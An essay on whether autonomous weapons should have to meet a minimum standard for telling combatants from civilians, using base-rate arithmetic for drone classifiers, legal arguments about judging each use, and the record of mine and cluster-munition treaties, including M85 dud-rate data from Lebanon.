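The presumption of civilian status makes more sense as a ban on attacking someone without information that bears on that person's status than as an instruction to a commander to start by assuming that each person is probably a civilian. That assumption would be absurd in a trench where 99 people out of 100 are enemy soldiers. How much information a machine needs about a person depends heavily on what share of the people present are fighters.

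### When most people are civilians

Suppose 1,000 people pass through the valley in a week, and 50 of them are enemy combatants. The drone's classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. On average, it flags 47.5 combatants correctly and 47.5 of the 950 civilians by mistake. Half of its strikes are therefore wrongful, even though the classifier is 95% accurate.

The cause is the base rate, the share of lawful targets among the people the weapon will meet. To keep catching 95% of the combatants while making 99% of its strikes on lawful targets, the drone would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1 in 20 civilians to roughly 1 in 2,000. Even demonstrating such a rate would take thousands of tests.

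Writing the probabilities as odds separates what the machine contributes from what the place contributes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a person is a combatant before the machine senses anything, here 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the machine is to flag a given combatant than a given civilian, here 95% divided by 5%, or 19. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so half the strikes are wrongful. In terms of odds, the earlier threshold is simply that a strike qualifies only if the posterior odds are better than *k* to 1. If *k* is 100, the machine needs a likelihood ratio of more than 1,900 in this valley.

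Repeated looks could produce a ratio that high if the drone's errors on each pass were independent, but they seldom are. With independent errors, a drone that struck only people it had flagged on three separate passes would have a ratio of 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859. It would still flag 86% of the combatants and only 1 civilian in 8,000. In practice, a sickle that looks like a rifle on the first pass will probably look like one on the third.

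A mine explodes under combatants and civilians alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the mix of its victims matches the mix of people who pass. The civilian share of casualties could therefore rise when refugees went home, even though the mines had not changed. The ratio can also fall below 1, as it probably did in Kuwait, where coalition troops could avoid the mines better than fleeing civilians.

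The next table compares a mine with the 95% classifier in four invented places. The last column shows the highest rate at which a machine that caught 95% of combatants could flag civilians and still satisfy a *k* of 100.

| Place | Combatants per 1,000 people | Wrongful share of a mine's strikes | Wrongful share of the classifier's strikes | False alarm rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 900 | 10% | 0.6% | 1 in 12 |
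| Contested village | 500 | 50% | 5% | 1 in 105 |
| The valley | 50 | 95% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Market town | 1 | 99.9% | 98% | 1 in 105,000 |

The same classifier meets the limit at the front and fails it everywhere else, so a certificate that it was "safe to 99%" would mean nothing unless it specified where the army intended to use it. Even a mine could meet the limit in some places. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) notes that armies can use anti-personnel mines to defend fixed installations, in marked areas fenced off from civilians. On a path where 995 of every 1,000 walkers were enemy soldiers, a mine would satisfy a *k* of 100 even though it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. States that wanted to rule this out could also require a minimum likelihood ratio, so that a machine always had to have some evidence about the person it was striking.

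The likelihood ratio depends on which civilians are present, so it is not a fixed property of the machine either. In the earlier invented test, the drone struck 90% of the fighters, 12% of the armed herders and 2% of the other civilians. Its ratio was 45 against ordinary civilians but only 7.5 against herders. Moving the drone from a town to high pasture could cut its ratio to a sixth, even if the proportion of fighters stayed the same.

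"Error rate" is ambiguous too, because it can mean the share of strikes that are wrongful or each civilian's chance of being struck. At the front line in the table, a machine could satisfy a *k* of 100 while killing 1 in 12 of the civilians who stayed, because it would also kill so many soldiers. Simpson and Müller's concern for each person's risk would count heavily against allowing this. If states instead capped every civilian's risk at 1 in 2,000, the front would be much safer for civilians, but about a third of the strikes in the market town would be wrongful. Supporters of a fixed limit probably need both rules, and both require an army to know who is living where it fights.

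They also need an accurate count afterwards. Just Security recounts that the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians. That was over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate of less than 1 in 150. The figures include bystanders near real targets, so they are not rates of wrongful strikes. But if the limit had been 1 civilian-killing strike in 100, the coalition would have appeared to meet it by its own count while exceeding it twentyfold by the journalists' count.

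### Rights and expected cost

Many people would object that a villager's right to life should not be weighed against military advantage at all. If nobody may kill one innocent person to gain a military advantage, it seems odd that a large enough advantage could justify a 1% chance of doing so. But anyone who takes this view needs another way to decide which risks are acceptable. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum, 2017) sets out the familiar dilemma that nearly everything is forbidden if any risk of violating a right makes an action wrong, while nearly everything is allowed if only a certain violation does.

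Tenenbaum thinks moral rules can take account of risk without multiplying values by probabilities. Suppose a driver wants to take a truck across farmland where children often play and can't be seen from the high cab. The driver may not do this to sell wheat, and Tenenbaum thinks it would still be wrong with famine relief on board if the danger to the children were high. At harvest time, when adults strictly keep the children away, the driver with the famine relief should cross. Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to intentional actions, and that probability matters here because a change in the risk changes what kind of action the driver is performing.

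On this view, launching the drone over an emptied front line is a different kind of act from launching it over the valley, where every second strike hits a civilian. Supporters of a fixed limit could accept this and treat their figure as a rough marker of where one kind of act becomes the other. But they could no longer derive the figure from *k*, because Tenenbaum also counts thresholds that vary with the seriousness of the wrong as a form of multiplication. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), however, argue in *Axiological absolutism and risk* that someone who believes no number of minor benefits can outweigh a life can still use orthodox expected utility theory to decide under risk.

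The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a further problem for a threshold on individual strikes. If each strike is 99% likely to be lawful, each one passes a 99% threshold. But the chance of at least one wrongful killing is 63% over 100 independent strikes, and close to certain over 1,000. An army could then be permitted to make each strike but apparently not all of them together. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights belong to individual people, not collections of them, so risks to different people do not add up to a violation.

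That answer suits a soldier who decides about one person at a time. It is less convincing for a defence ministry that approves enough drones for a thousand strikes in one decision, expecting about ten wrongful deaths. Governments also approve roads and medicines knowing that some people will die, but those deaths do not come from targeting anyone. The law reflects this difference. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that the law tolerates some foreseeable deaths among bystanders but never allows an attacker to make civilians the target. It sets no quota of farmers whom an army may shoot after mistaking them for fighters.

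Defenders of a limit can reply that the law already allows for honest mistakes. As Wood notes, Additional Protocol I protects enemies who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so the test is what an attacker ought to have seen. A soldier who reasonably mistakes one farmer for a fighter may have broken no rule. It is harder to call the tenth such death a reasonable mistake if the army expected ten before it launched its drones.

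## The case for judging each use rather than the machine

A classifier that is good enough for a front line can be far too poor for a market town, so a single pass mark for machines may be the wrong kind of rule. Some lawyers and philosophers would instead judge each use separately. A machine that is bad at telling combatants from civilians would have few lawful uses and a better one would have more, but no treaty would have to set a minimum standard.

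### Duties on people

The duty of distinction falls on the people who use a weapon, so the law has never required a rifle or a bomb to tell a soldier from a child. Wood argues that critics who condemn autonomous weapon systems for failing to recognise civilians are therefore applying a standard that is not in the law. A commander must know what a system does reliably, what it does badly and whom it is likely to hit by mistake where it will be used. These facts may rule out particular uses, but they do not make the system itself unlawful.

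The law bans weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that this ban would cover very few machines. Their example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to hit a particular target in a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But the missile itself was lawful, because Iraq could have fired it lawfully at troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude by the same reasoning that even a machine that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is lawful if armies can use it where there are no civilians.

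Schmitt and Thurnher's conditions make this view less permissive than it sounds. They judge a weapon by its intended use, so an anti-personnel machine designed for cities must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants, or it is unlawful everywhere. A machine designed for empty places must be kept there by a limited range or a programmed boundary. It arguably needs a time limit too, because few places are always empty. The view therefore sets a threshold for machines meant for cities, but Schmitt and Thurnher do not say how high it is.

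Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that an attack should be judged by whether it complies with the law, not by how much control a human had over the weapon. The duty to take precautions falls on everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, including the commander who orders a machine into battle. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target in poor weather without seeing it. The pilot relies on the aircraft's computer and on the staff and lawyers who checked the target beforehand. Few people would call that attack unlawful just because the pilot had so little control.

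The example does not fully support Jensen's argument, because somebody had chosen the pilot's target, but nobody has chosen the man the drone in the valley will strike. Jensen also sets a stricter requirement than the other defenders of this view, writing that states may not develop or use an autonomous weapon "that cannot apply precautions, including the principle of distinction". Read literally, that would forbid Schmitt and Thurnher's undiscriminating machine even in an empty desert.

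### Discrimination from outside the machine

Warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The gun's computer identifies targets by crude criteria such as speed and altitude, but very little except a missile flies at a warship that fast and that low. Sailors also watch the gun and can stop it. A radar-seeking missile homes in on radio emissions, and Wood points out that it may strike civilian radar stations, so its user must find out whether any are within reach. In both cases, distinguishing military from civilian targets depends mostly on the surroundings and on what people know about them.

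Commanders can add safeguards to the machine's own ability to identify targets. Schmitt and Thurnher think the law would require them to send a reconnaissance drone first if that were feasible and would measurably improve identification. Commanders must also switch on any sensor that helps to tell military aircraft from civilian ones wherever civilian aircraft might appear. Barriers can keep people out of the area. Time limits matter because the commander's knowledge goes out of date as people change their routines. The order to launch is the "decisive juncture", and it generally becomes less reasonable the longer the machine runs on old instructions.

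A commander can also narrow what the machine treats as a target. Where fighters wear ordinary clothes, Wood would have it treat each person as a civilian until that person commits a hostile act, such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops. The machine would then miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, which Wood accepts for the sake of caution.

A munition's sensor might respond to any large, hot piece of machinery. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning, whether an army may use such a munition depends almost entirely on where the army would use it.

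| Place | What could set it off | What its user would have to do | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, far from shipping routes | Warships, and perhaps a merchant ship off course | Check for other ships; limit the munition's range and running time | Yes |
| Empty desert around a tank formation | Tanks, army lorries, and perhaps a trader's lorry | Scout the area; keep the munition inside it; stop it before the battle moves | Yes |
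| City street | Tanks, buses, ambulances and delivery lorries | Clear the street of civilian traffic and keep it clear | No, unless the user could really do this |

The sensor is equally crude in all three places, and only the base rate changes. The ICRC agrees that armies mostly work this way now. They use most AWS where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them. But the ICRC also sees armies taking an interest in a wider range of targets and settings.

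It is easier to claim that an area contains no civilians than to guarantee it. Supporters of automatic sentry guns in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea have reasoned that anyone who enters it must be a combatant. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) quotes a Samsung engineer as saying, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy". But North Koreans have occasionally crossed the zone to defect, and a South Korean civilian has crossed it once. A soldier who walks south to surrender is no longer an enemy, even though he has crossed the line.

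Choosing the right place can thus protect civilians but does nothing for soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. Wood replies that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream and see that he has no weapon, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, so the law does not expect the pilot to recognise who is wounded. A drone user's duties would likewise depend on what the drone's sensors could detect.

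This is a fair description of how the law treats pilots. But as a rule for machines, it would let an army reduce its legal duties by buying worse cameras for its drones, because the army would then know less about the wounded. The ICRC rejects a similar excuse where civilians are concerned, arguing that using an autonomous weapon does not release an army from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. But the duty to choose the less harmful weapon concerns harm to civilians, so it would do little for the man in the trench.

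### When commanders expect mistakes

Wood tests the argument on a machine that its users know will kill some civilians by mistake. An army wants to destroy a command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work inside. The centre is important enough that the law would tolerate up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and might harm people in the office next door. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the army may send the drone, and that it may not drop the bomb instead, since attackers must choose the means that does least harm to civilians.

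One could object that the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, whereas the drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood answers that an attack is an act, and only people act. The drone executes a process, much as a shell follows its path. On this view, the attack is the commander's decision to send the drone, and the commander is aiming at the command centre. The cleaner's death is therefore incidental harm whichever weapon causes it.

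The drone in this case is hard to reject because it saves lives. But suppose a drone shot everyone in the building without checking what they were wearing. It would kill at most ten civilians and spare the office next door, so by Wood's reasoning, it would also be preferable if the bomb were the only alternative. Once the machine's errors count as incidental harm, its ability to discriminate matters only because it affects how many people die.

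The argument also depends on the commander having a specific target, such as a command centre. In the valley, the commander has no building to aim at, and the drone selects which people to attack. An army might call the valley itself the objective, since land can become a military objective because of its location, but that would not make the people walking across it lawful targets.

The example also leaves out a third option, the same drone with a soldier watching through its camera who can recognise a mop. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the law would forbid the autonomous version if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. That rule could exclude many uses of AWS. It would have the least effect where the enemy is jamming radio links, which is also where armies have the most reason to want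 autonomy.

### What the user must foresee

The ICRC and Wood agree that people, not machines, carry out attacks, and that the law must be applied to the decision to activate the weapon. Legally, they differ mainly over what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts each strike separately, while Wood counts the whole deployment as one attack.

The two readings can lead to different decisions about the command centre, where the commander knows that the drone will probably select some cleaners. On the ICRC's reading, the commander may not launch, because he or she cannot ensure that every possible strike will be lawful. On Wood's reading, the commander weighs the expected deaths against the military advantage and may go ahead.

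How attacks are counted also affects the weighing of harm against advantage. The ICRC would let a commander consider several strikes together when they serve a single objective, as when munitions search for and strike the separate radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise the advantage of each strike must justify the harm it does. A commander who kept drones over the valley for a week could not use the killing of a guerrilla leader on Friday to justify killing a farmer's family beside a minor target on Monday, but could try to if the whole week counted as one attack.

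Additional Protocol I does not settle the matter. It defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits Wood's point that machines do not act, but it does not specify how many attacks one launch can contain. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this and on when an attack begins. The ICRC's reading seems to fit the purpose of the rules better. The Protocol protects individual civilians as well as the civilian population, and a cleaner gains little from a protection that depends on how many other people the drone identifies correctly.

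The two sides also differ over how sure the user must be. The ICRC wants users to vouch for every strike, although they need to consider only relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes. Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether sending the weapon was reasonable, given how much of its surroundings the weapon could assess, how accurately it could do so, and how fast those surroundings were changing.

Taken literally, the ICRC's demand is stricter than the standard for a gunner, who may reasonably mistake a tractor for a tank in fog. But the gunner is judging one object, while the drone's user is responsible for an unknown number of people. On the open sea, both the ICRC's test and a test of reasonableness would usually allow the launch, because the user has little to foresee. In a town, the ICRC's test would nearly always forbid it, while the reasonableness test would leave the decision to the commander.

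### The stricter rule for police

Judging each use is much more restrictive when the state is enforcing the law than when it is fighting a war. In war, soldiers may kill people because they belong to the enemy's forces. Brehm explains that human rights law allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary against a particular person at a particular moment, because that person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus indicate that the authorities must still make that judgement when someone enters a forbidden area, ignores a warning or carries a weapon.

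Lethal force outside combat is harder to justify when a sentry gun uses it, because there is no guard in danger to defend. Brehm concludes that a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside combat, which leaves hardly any room for autonomous weapon systems. One possible exception is a rifle that fires in the split second when a hostage-taker is exposed, with people supervising throughout.

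The stricter rule can apply during wars too. An army could not lawfully surround a prison camp with machines that shot anyone who tried to escape, because guards must treat shooting as an extreme measure and give a warning first. A commander who judges each use must therefore know which body of law governs it, and keep checking whether that has changed, because a crowd of protesters may gather at a base that a machine is guarding against attack.

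### Fenced and watched mines

On this view, a mine was never unlawful in itself. Although a mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, an army could lawfully lay mines on ground that no civilian could enter. The 1996 mines protocol took much the same approach, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long some mines could remain active. Most states nevertheless chose a ban the following year, before anyone could see how the new rules worked. They relied on evidence from earlier wars that armies seldom followed such rules.

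Careful precautions could fail as well. Brehm describes how Turkish security forces laid mines around their station, fenced them, put up warning signs and told the nearby villagers about them. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the area and lost a leg. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights found the precautions "clearly insufficient", especially because the mines lay on the village's grazing land. The judgment has limited weight as a precedent, since the court relied partly on a treaty that did not exist when the boy was injured. But the security forces had taken most of the measures that defenders of fenced mines recommend.

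Some of the reasons for this failure do not apply to the drone. A mine keeps working long after its user's knowledge of the area is out of date, whereas a drone with an hour's battery stops while that knowledge is still fairly current. The drone also needs no fence for anyone to maintain, because its boundary is in its software. But that boundary has other weaknesses. The ICRC warns that an enemy may feed false signals to a weapon's sensors, and a shepherd cannot see where the boundary lies. Sentry guns and munitions that lie in wait for weeks would, like mines, keep working after their users' knowledge is out of date.

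Armed drones would depend on soldiers' discipline almost as much as mines do. A commander who has drones suited to the desert but too few troops to hold a village will be tempted to send the drones to the village. The army could restrict them to certain areas, but it could also lift the restriction. Few armies have handled mines as carefully as India's and Pakistan's did. Better sensors would reduce the harm when a commander broke the rules, which is a reason to require some minimum ability to tell combatants from civilians, even in a machine whose lawful use depends on where people send it.

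## How performance thresholds fared in earlier weapons treaties

A minimum standard for machines has to take a form that governments will accept and inspectors can check. States have tried to write such standards for other weapons since 1907. They set rules for how soon a mine must become harmless, argued for years over how many bomblets may fail to explode, and in one case required a weapon to detect a target before exploding. They never required a weapon to tell combatants from civilians to a stated degree, but these precedents are the closest evidence on whether a capability threshold for autonomous weapons could work as law.

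### Sea mines that switch themselves off

In 1907, states meeting at The Hague agreed on rules for sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. The preamble, as printed by the US State Department, describes a ban on such mines as impossible for the time being. The convention allowed navies to lay drifting mines only if the mines were built to become harmless within an hour, and it required moored mines to become harmless once they broke loose. Both rules governed how mines were built, and the convention neither set a tolerable failure rate nor required any test.

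Navies that lacked such mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", but the convention set no deadline. Its rules also applied only in wars where every belligerent had joined, so a single outsider could release all the others. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also doesn't strictly cover modern influence mines, which respond to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure, because the drafters wrote their standard for mines triggered by contact. The article nevertheless finds that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines, so its principle remained relevant after its technical details became outdated.

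### Mines that destroy themselves

The 1996 mines protocol set numerical limits on how often a device could fail. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those laid by hand outside fenced and guarded minefields. At most 10% of the mines an army activates may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, typically a battery that runs down, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

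The argument for self-destructing mines is that they don't last as long as ordinary ones. Nearly all would be inert within a season, and the army would still have had its barrier during the fighting. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* opposes these mines but grants that, in theory, a mine that soon blows itself up is preferable to one that lasts for decades.

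Human Rights Watch objected that safer mines would still endanger civilians, who would go on stepping on them. Clearance would be less dangerous but would take as much time and money as before, perhaps more, presumably because deminers cannot tell an inert mine from a live one by sight. Armies might also scatter these mines at random and in large numbers, which could endanger civilians more than ordinary mines do.

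A hypothetical example shows when that last objection holds. Suppose an army that would have laid 1,000 ordinary mines by hand scatters 20,000 self-destructing ones instead, because they are quick to deliver and it expects them not to last. In the first days, people in the area face 20 times as many live mines. After 30 days, up to 2,000 could still be live, twice the number of ordinary mines the army would have laid. After 120 days, no more than 20 would be live, compared with nearly all of the 1,000 ordinary ones. The objection from Human Rights Watch would therefore hold for the first month, but over the following decades the self-destructing mines would pose less danger, as their defenders argue.

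Neither figure in the protocol measures how well a weapon tells combatants from civilians. A mine's short life protects civilians only indirectly, by making it more likely that the mine has stopped working before refugees return. The drone in the valley, with an hour's battery, would easily meet both thresholds even if it shot every farmer it saw.

The protocol also created no body to test whether mines met the figures, and most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether the following year, so the limits were never tested much. Researchers could test a numerical standard more rigorously for cluster munitions, by comparing the makers' figures with the unexploded submunitions left on the ground after a war.

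### The 1% proposal

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets do not explode on landing and lie in fields and gardens, much as mines do. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions proposed to permit those whose bomblets failed to explode less than 1% of the time.

*Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations (Borrie 2009), reports that Norway, which later led the campaign to ban cluster munitions, told the CCW in 2004 that it would accept a dud rate of no more than 1%, whatever the munition, climate or terrain. Norway was confident that its own artillery shells met this limit. Its officers called the shells "cargo ammunition" and did not regard them as cluster munitions until 2006, when a journalist and campaigners established that many of them contained the M85, an Israeli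 bomblet that British forces had fired in Iraq.

British officials had also said that no more than 1% of their M85s would fail. Their own tests in 2005 found that 2.3% failed, and Norwegian tests that year found that over 2% did. Richard Moyes, who then worked for the campaign group Landmine Action and later wrote Article 36's paper on target profiles, suspected that nobody had derived the 1% from an estimate of civilian harm. Makers and armies had probably chosen it because it was the lowest rate they could reach in tests.

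The 2006 war in Lebanon made the question urgent. Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets into the south, most of them old American types without self-destruct devices, and the United Nations clearance centre there estimated that about a quarter had failed. In February 2007 Norway began negotiations outside the CCW for a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase could be read to permit cluster munitions that caused acceptable harm, and about 15 states, mostly American allies, hoped to keep some of theirs on that basis. Germany proposed a protocol within the CCW that would have let armies use "reliable" and "accurate" cluster munitions for another ten years, with reliability defined by a 1% limit on failures. Other governments wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct device.

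A 1% limit on the dud rate would have greatly reduced the number of unexploded bomblets if armies had met it. The clearance centre estimated that bomblets in southern Lebanon left about a million duds. At a 1% dud rate, they would have left about 40,000. Opponents of the limit argued both that armies could not meet it and that 40,000 duds would still be far too many.

### What the bomblets did in Lebanon

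The M85 was the best available case for the threshold. It was carefully built, it carried a back-up charge meant to detonate it some seconds later if it failed to explode on landing, and negotiators widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet of its kind. In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern checked how it had performed in Lebanon. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute. Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, and helped lead the international campaign for a ban.

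The Israeli army had not released figures on what it fired or where, so the researchers worked backwards from the debris. Each shell held 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a separate base unit. By finding these parts, clearance teams could work out how many shells had opened over a site, and so how many bomblets had fallen there. They then searched the surface and the soil beneath it for duds. The study left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, although these scattered duds too, because it aimed to measure the bomblet and not the gunner. Of six sites that the researchers examined in detail, three allowed a firm calculation:

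| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

One of the 19 duds in the first row had already killed a goat.

Together these make 42 duds out of 392 bomblets, or nearly 11%. The sample is small, only eight shells, and not random. King and colleagues acknowledge that the sites came from a list of places where people had reported unexploded bomblets, so a site where every bomblet had worked would never have appeared on it. But this selection cannot easily explain a shell with a 12% failure rate if the true rate was 1%. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, a shell would leave six or more duds, about 12% of its load, only about once in 100,000 firings. Failures may well cluster, however,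 because all the bomblets in a shell go through the same flight, so the average across Lebanon could have been lower than at these sites. Norway's defence research institute, quoted in Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, thought a rate between 5% and 10% likely and found very little support for one as low as 1%.

Earlier reports from Iraq suggest the same, though the evidence is weaker. British commanders had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who surveyed strikes around Basra remembered finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which implies a rate of about 4% to 8%. Human Rights Watch reported that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British troops into taking less care with the weapon. If so, the promised figure may have led soldiers to use the bomblets in places where they would not have used a weapon they distrusted.

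### Why the tests had misled

Norway's 2006 tests were among the most careful any army had published. Gunners fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto a range, 104 failed, and the army reported a failure rate of 1.11%. Nobody appears to have falsified the results, but the range differed from a battlefield in important ways.

The trial took place on flat, hard gravel, where the main fuse nearly always worked. The self-destruct device, which was supposed to make the M85 acceptable, was therefore rarely needed. It set off only 26 bomblets and failed to destroy another nine that were armed. The trial of more than 9,000 bomblets thus tested just 35 of these devices, and about a quarter of them failed. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38%, only slightly higher. On mud, snow or thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on the device.

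The sites in Lebanon were mostly stony, so soft ground cannot explain the results there. The speed at which the shells spun may explain part of them. An M85 bomblet arms by spinning, but a shell that spins too fast damages its bomblets as it throws them out. The Norwegian gunners saw failures rise when the shell turned more than about 160 times a second, and with their strongest charge the failure rate reached 1.47%. Armies with longer gun barrels, including Israel's, can use an even stronger charge, which would spin the shell about 200 times a second. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges it used, but a Norwegian test could not have shown the effect of that stronger charge, because no Norwegian gun could fire it.

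Combat causes errors that tests on a range exclude. A tired crew may set the timer wrongly or misjudge the height of a hillside, so that the shell opens too low for the bomblets to arm. The ribbon that steadies each bomblet can catch in an olive tree. Norway had once planted spruces on its range to check for this and found no bomblets hanging in them, but spruce branches are very different from olive branches. In 2006 the testers stopped for a day when the wind rose, because the noise interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions. Even Lebanon was a fairly easy setting, where professional gunners used well-kept ammunition and came under little fire.

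Even a perfect test would not have settled what counted as a failure. Some makers and governments counted only armed duds, which they called hazardous. By that method, the Norwegian trial produced nine failures, or about 0.1%, instead of 104. Germany's draft protocol used this narrower count. Norwegian researchers then put 133 unarmed duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 32 did.

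King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately check whether a munition met a maximum failure rate. An inspector would have to decide which gun, charge, ground and weather to test, and whether a good result in one setting could offset a bad one in another. Britain had already combined its 2.3% failure rate with an earlier rate of 0.74% to arrive at 1.9%. A trial large enough to establish a low rate would be expensive, and after a trial in a forest or swamp, people would have to search the site for live bomblets. No test fully reproduces the effects of ageing. Most governments also kept their results secret. In practice, each state and manufacturer would have certified its own weapons.

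Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) also argued, independently of its test results, that a maximum failure rate limits the share of bomblets that fail but not how many an army fires. When the group's secretary general re-released the study in 2025, he illustrated this with two versions of an American missile, one carrying a single warhead and the other 950 bomblets. If 10% of the warheads and bomblets failed, 500 missiles of the first kind would leave 50 duds and 500 of the second would leave 47,500. Similarly, drones that err less often than soldiers could still make more errors in total if they strike often enough.

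### The exemption that survived

More than 100 governments met in Dublin in May 2008 to finish the treaty. Don MacKay, a New Zealand diplomat, chaired the talks on what it would ban. Many states, including Lebanon, Mexico and Zambia, wanted no exemptions. Others proposed to exempt weapons that carried few bomblets, had self-destruct devices, were aimed directly at a target, or had sensors to find one. MacKay had the supporters of each exemption explain what harm such a weapon would cause to civilians, and often asked King for a technical opinion. He also planned to ask the states that wanted no exemptions what harm they could attribute to the weapons they wanted to ban.

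Most of the proposals did badly under this treatment. On the third day the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, told his delegation to work for a ban on bombs that caused unacceptable harm, and the agreed text later banned Britain's M85s. The exemption that remained, Article 2(2)(c), does not mention failure rates. Riordan observes in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal note for the United Nations, that the treaty takes no account of a cluster munition's reliability. A weapon must have five features to escape the ban, and the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* stresses that four are not enough.

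| Required feature | Shell with M85 bomblets | BONUS or SMArt 155 shell | American Sensor Fuzed Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No, it has 49 | Yes, it has two | No |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No, about 0.3 kg | Yes | No |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | No | Yes | Yes, according to its maker |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | No, the delay is a burning fuse | Yes | Maker cites several back-ups |
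| Each can also deactivate itself electronically | No | Yes | Maker cites several back-ups |

The French-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells for destroying armoured vehicles. Each releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground with sensors. A submunition that detects a vehicle fires a metal slug down at it, and one that finds nothing is designed to destroy itself.

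An inspector can check the first two features by opening a shell, then counting and weighing the submunitions. These limits also protect civilians if the maker's claims about reliability are wrong. If 10% of both kinds of submunition failed, an M85 shell would leave about five duds, while BONUS shells would leave one dud for every five shells fired. Negotiators who could not trust anyone's stated failure rate could still agree on a design that would limit the harm if the rate were high.

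The other three features are easier to claim than to prove. An inspector can confirm that a self-destruct device is present, but the M85 showed that such a device may not work reliably. Each submunition must also be designed to detect and engage a single "target object", but the treaty sets no minimum success rate and does not specify that the object must be military. Riordan reads the exemption as plainly meant for weapons against armoured vehicles, but a submunition that fired at any large warm vehicle, including a bus, would seem to fit the wording. Article 2(2)(c) is the closest that a major weapons treaty has come to requiring discrimination capacity, but it does not require a weapon to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

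### Critics and the combat record

Campaigners had gone to Dublin with the slogan "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", and some were angry to learn that their own negotiators had accepted an exemption. Moyes, one of those negotiators, had argued that the essential fault of cluster munitions was that they spread explosive force over an area. A shell that attacks two vehicles separately does not do this. The negotiators also pointed to the opening words of the exemption, which give its purpose as avoiding "indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of duds. They took this to mean that a weapon with all five features might still be banned if it caused such harm.

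The limits also suited particular governments. The figure of ten had a precedent in 2005, when the ethics council of Norway's state oil fund recommended excluding makers of other cluster munitions but sparing those whose weapons carried up to ten target-seeking submunitions. France and Norway both wanted to protect shells like BONUS. France also secured an upper weight limit, set at 20 kg in the treaty, so that a runway-cratering weapon with heavier submunitions fell outside the ban. Textron, which made the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, reasonably objected that its product also looked for individual targets. The weapon failed to qualify for the exemption because of the number and weight of its submunitions, regardless of how good its sensors were. A rule based on such simple features will sometimes ban a weapon that identifies targets better than one it allows.

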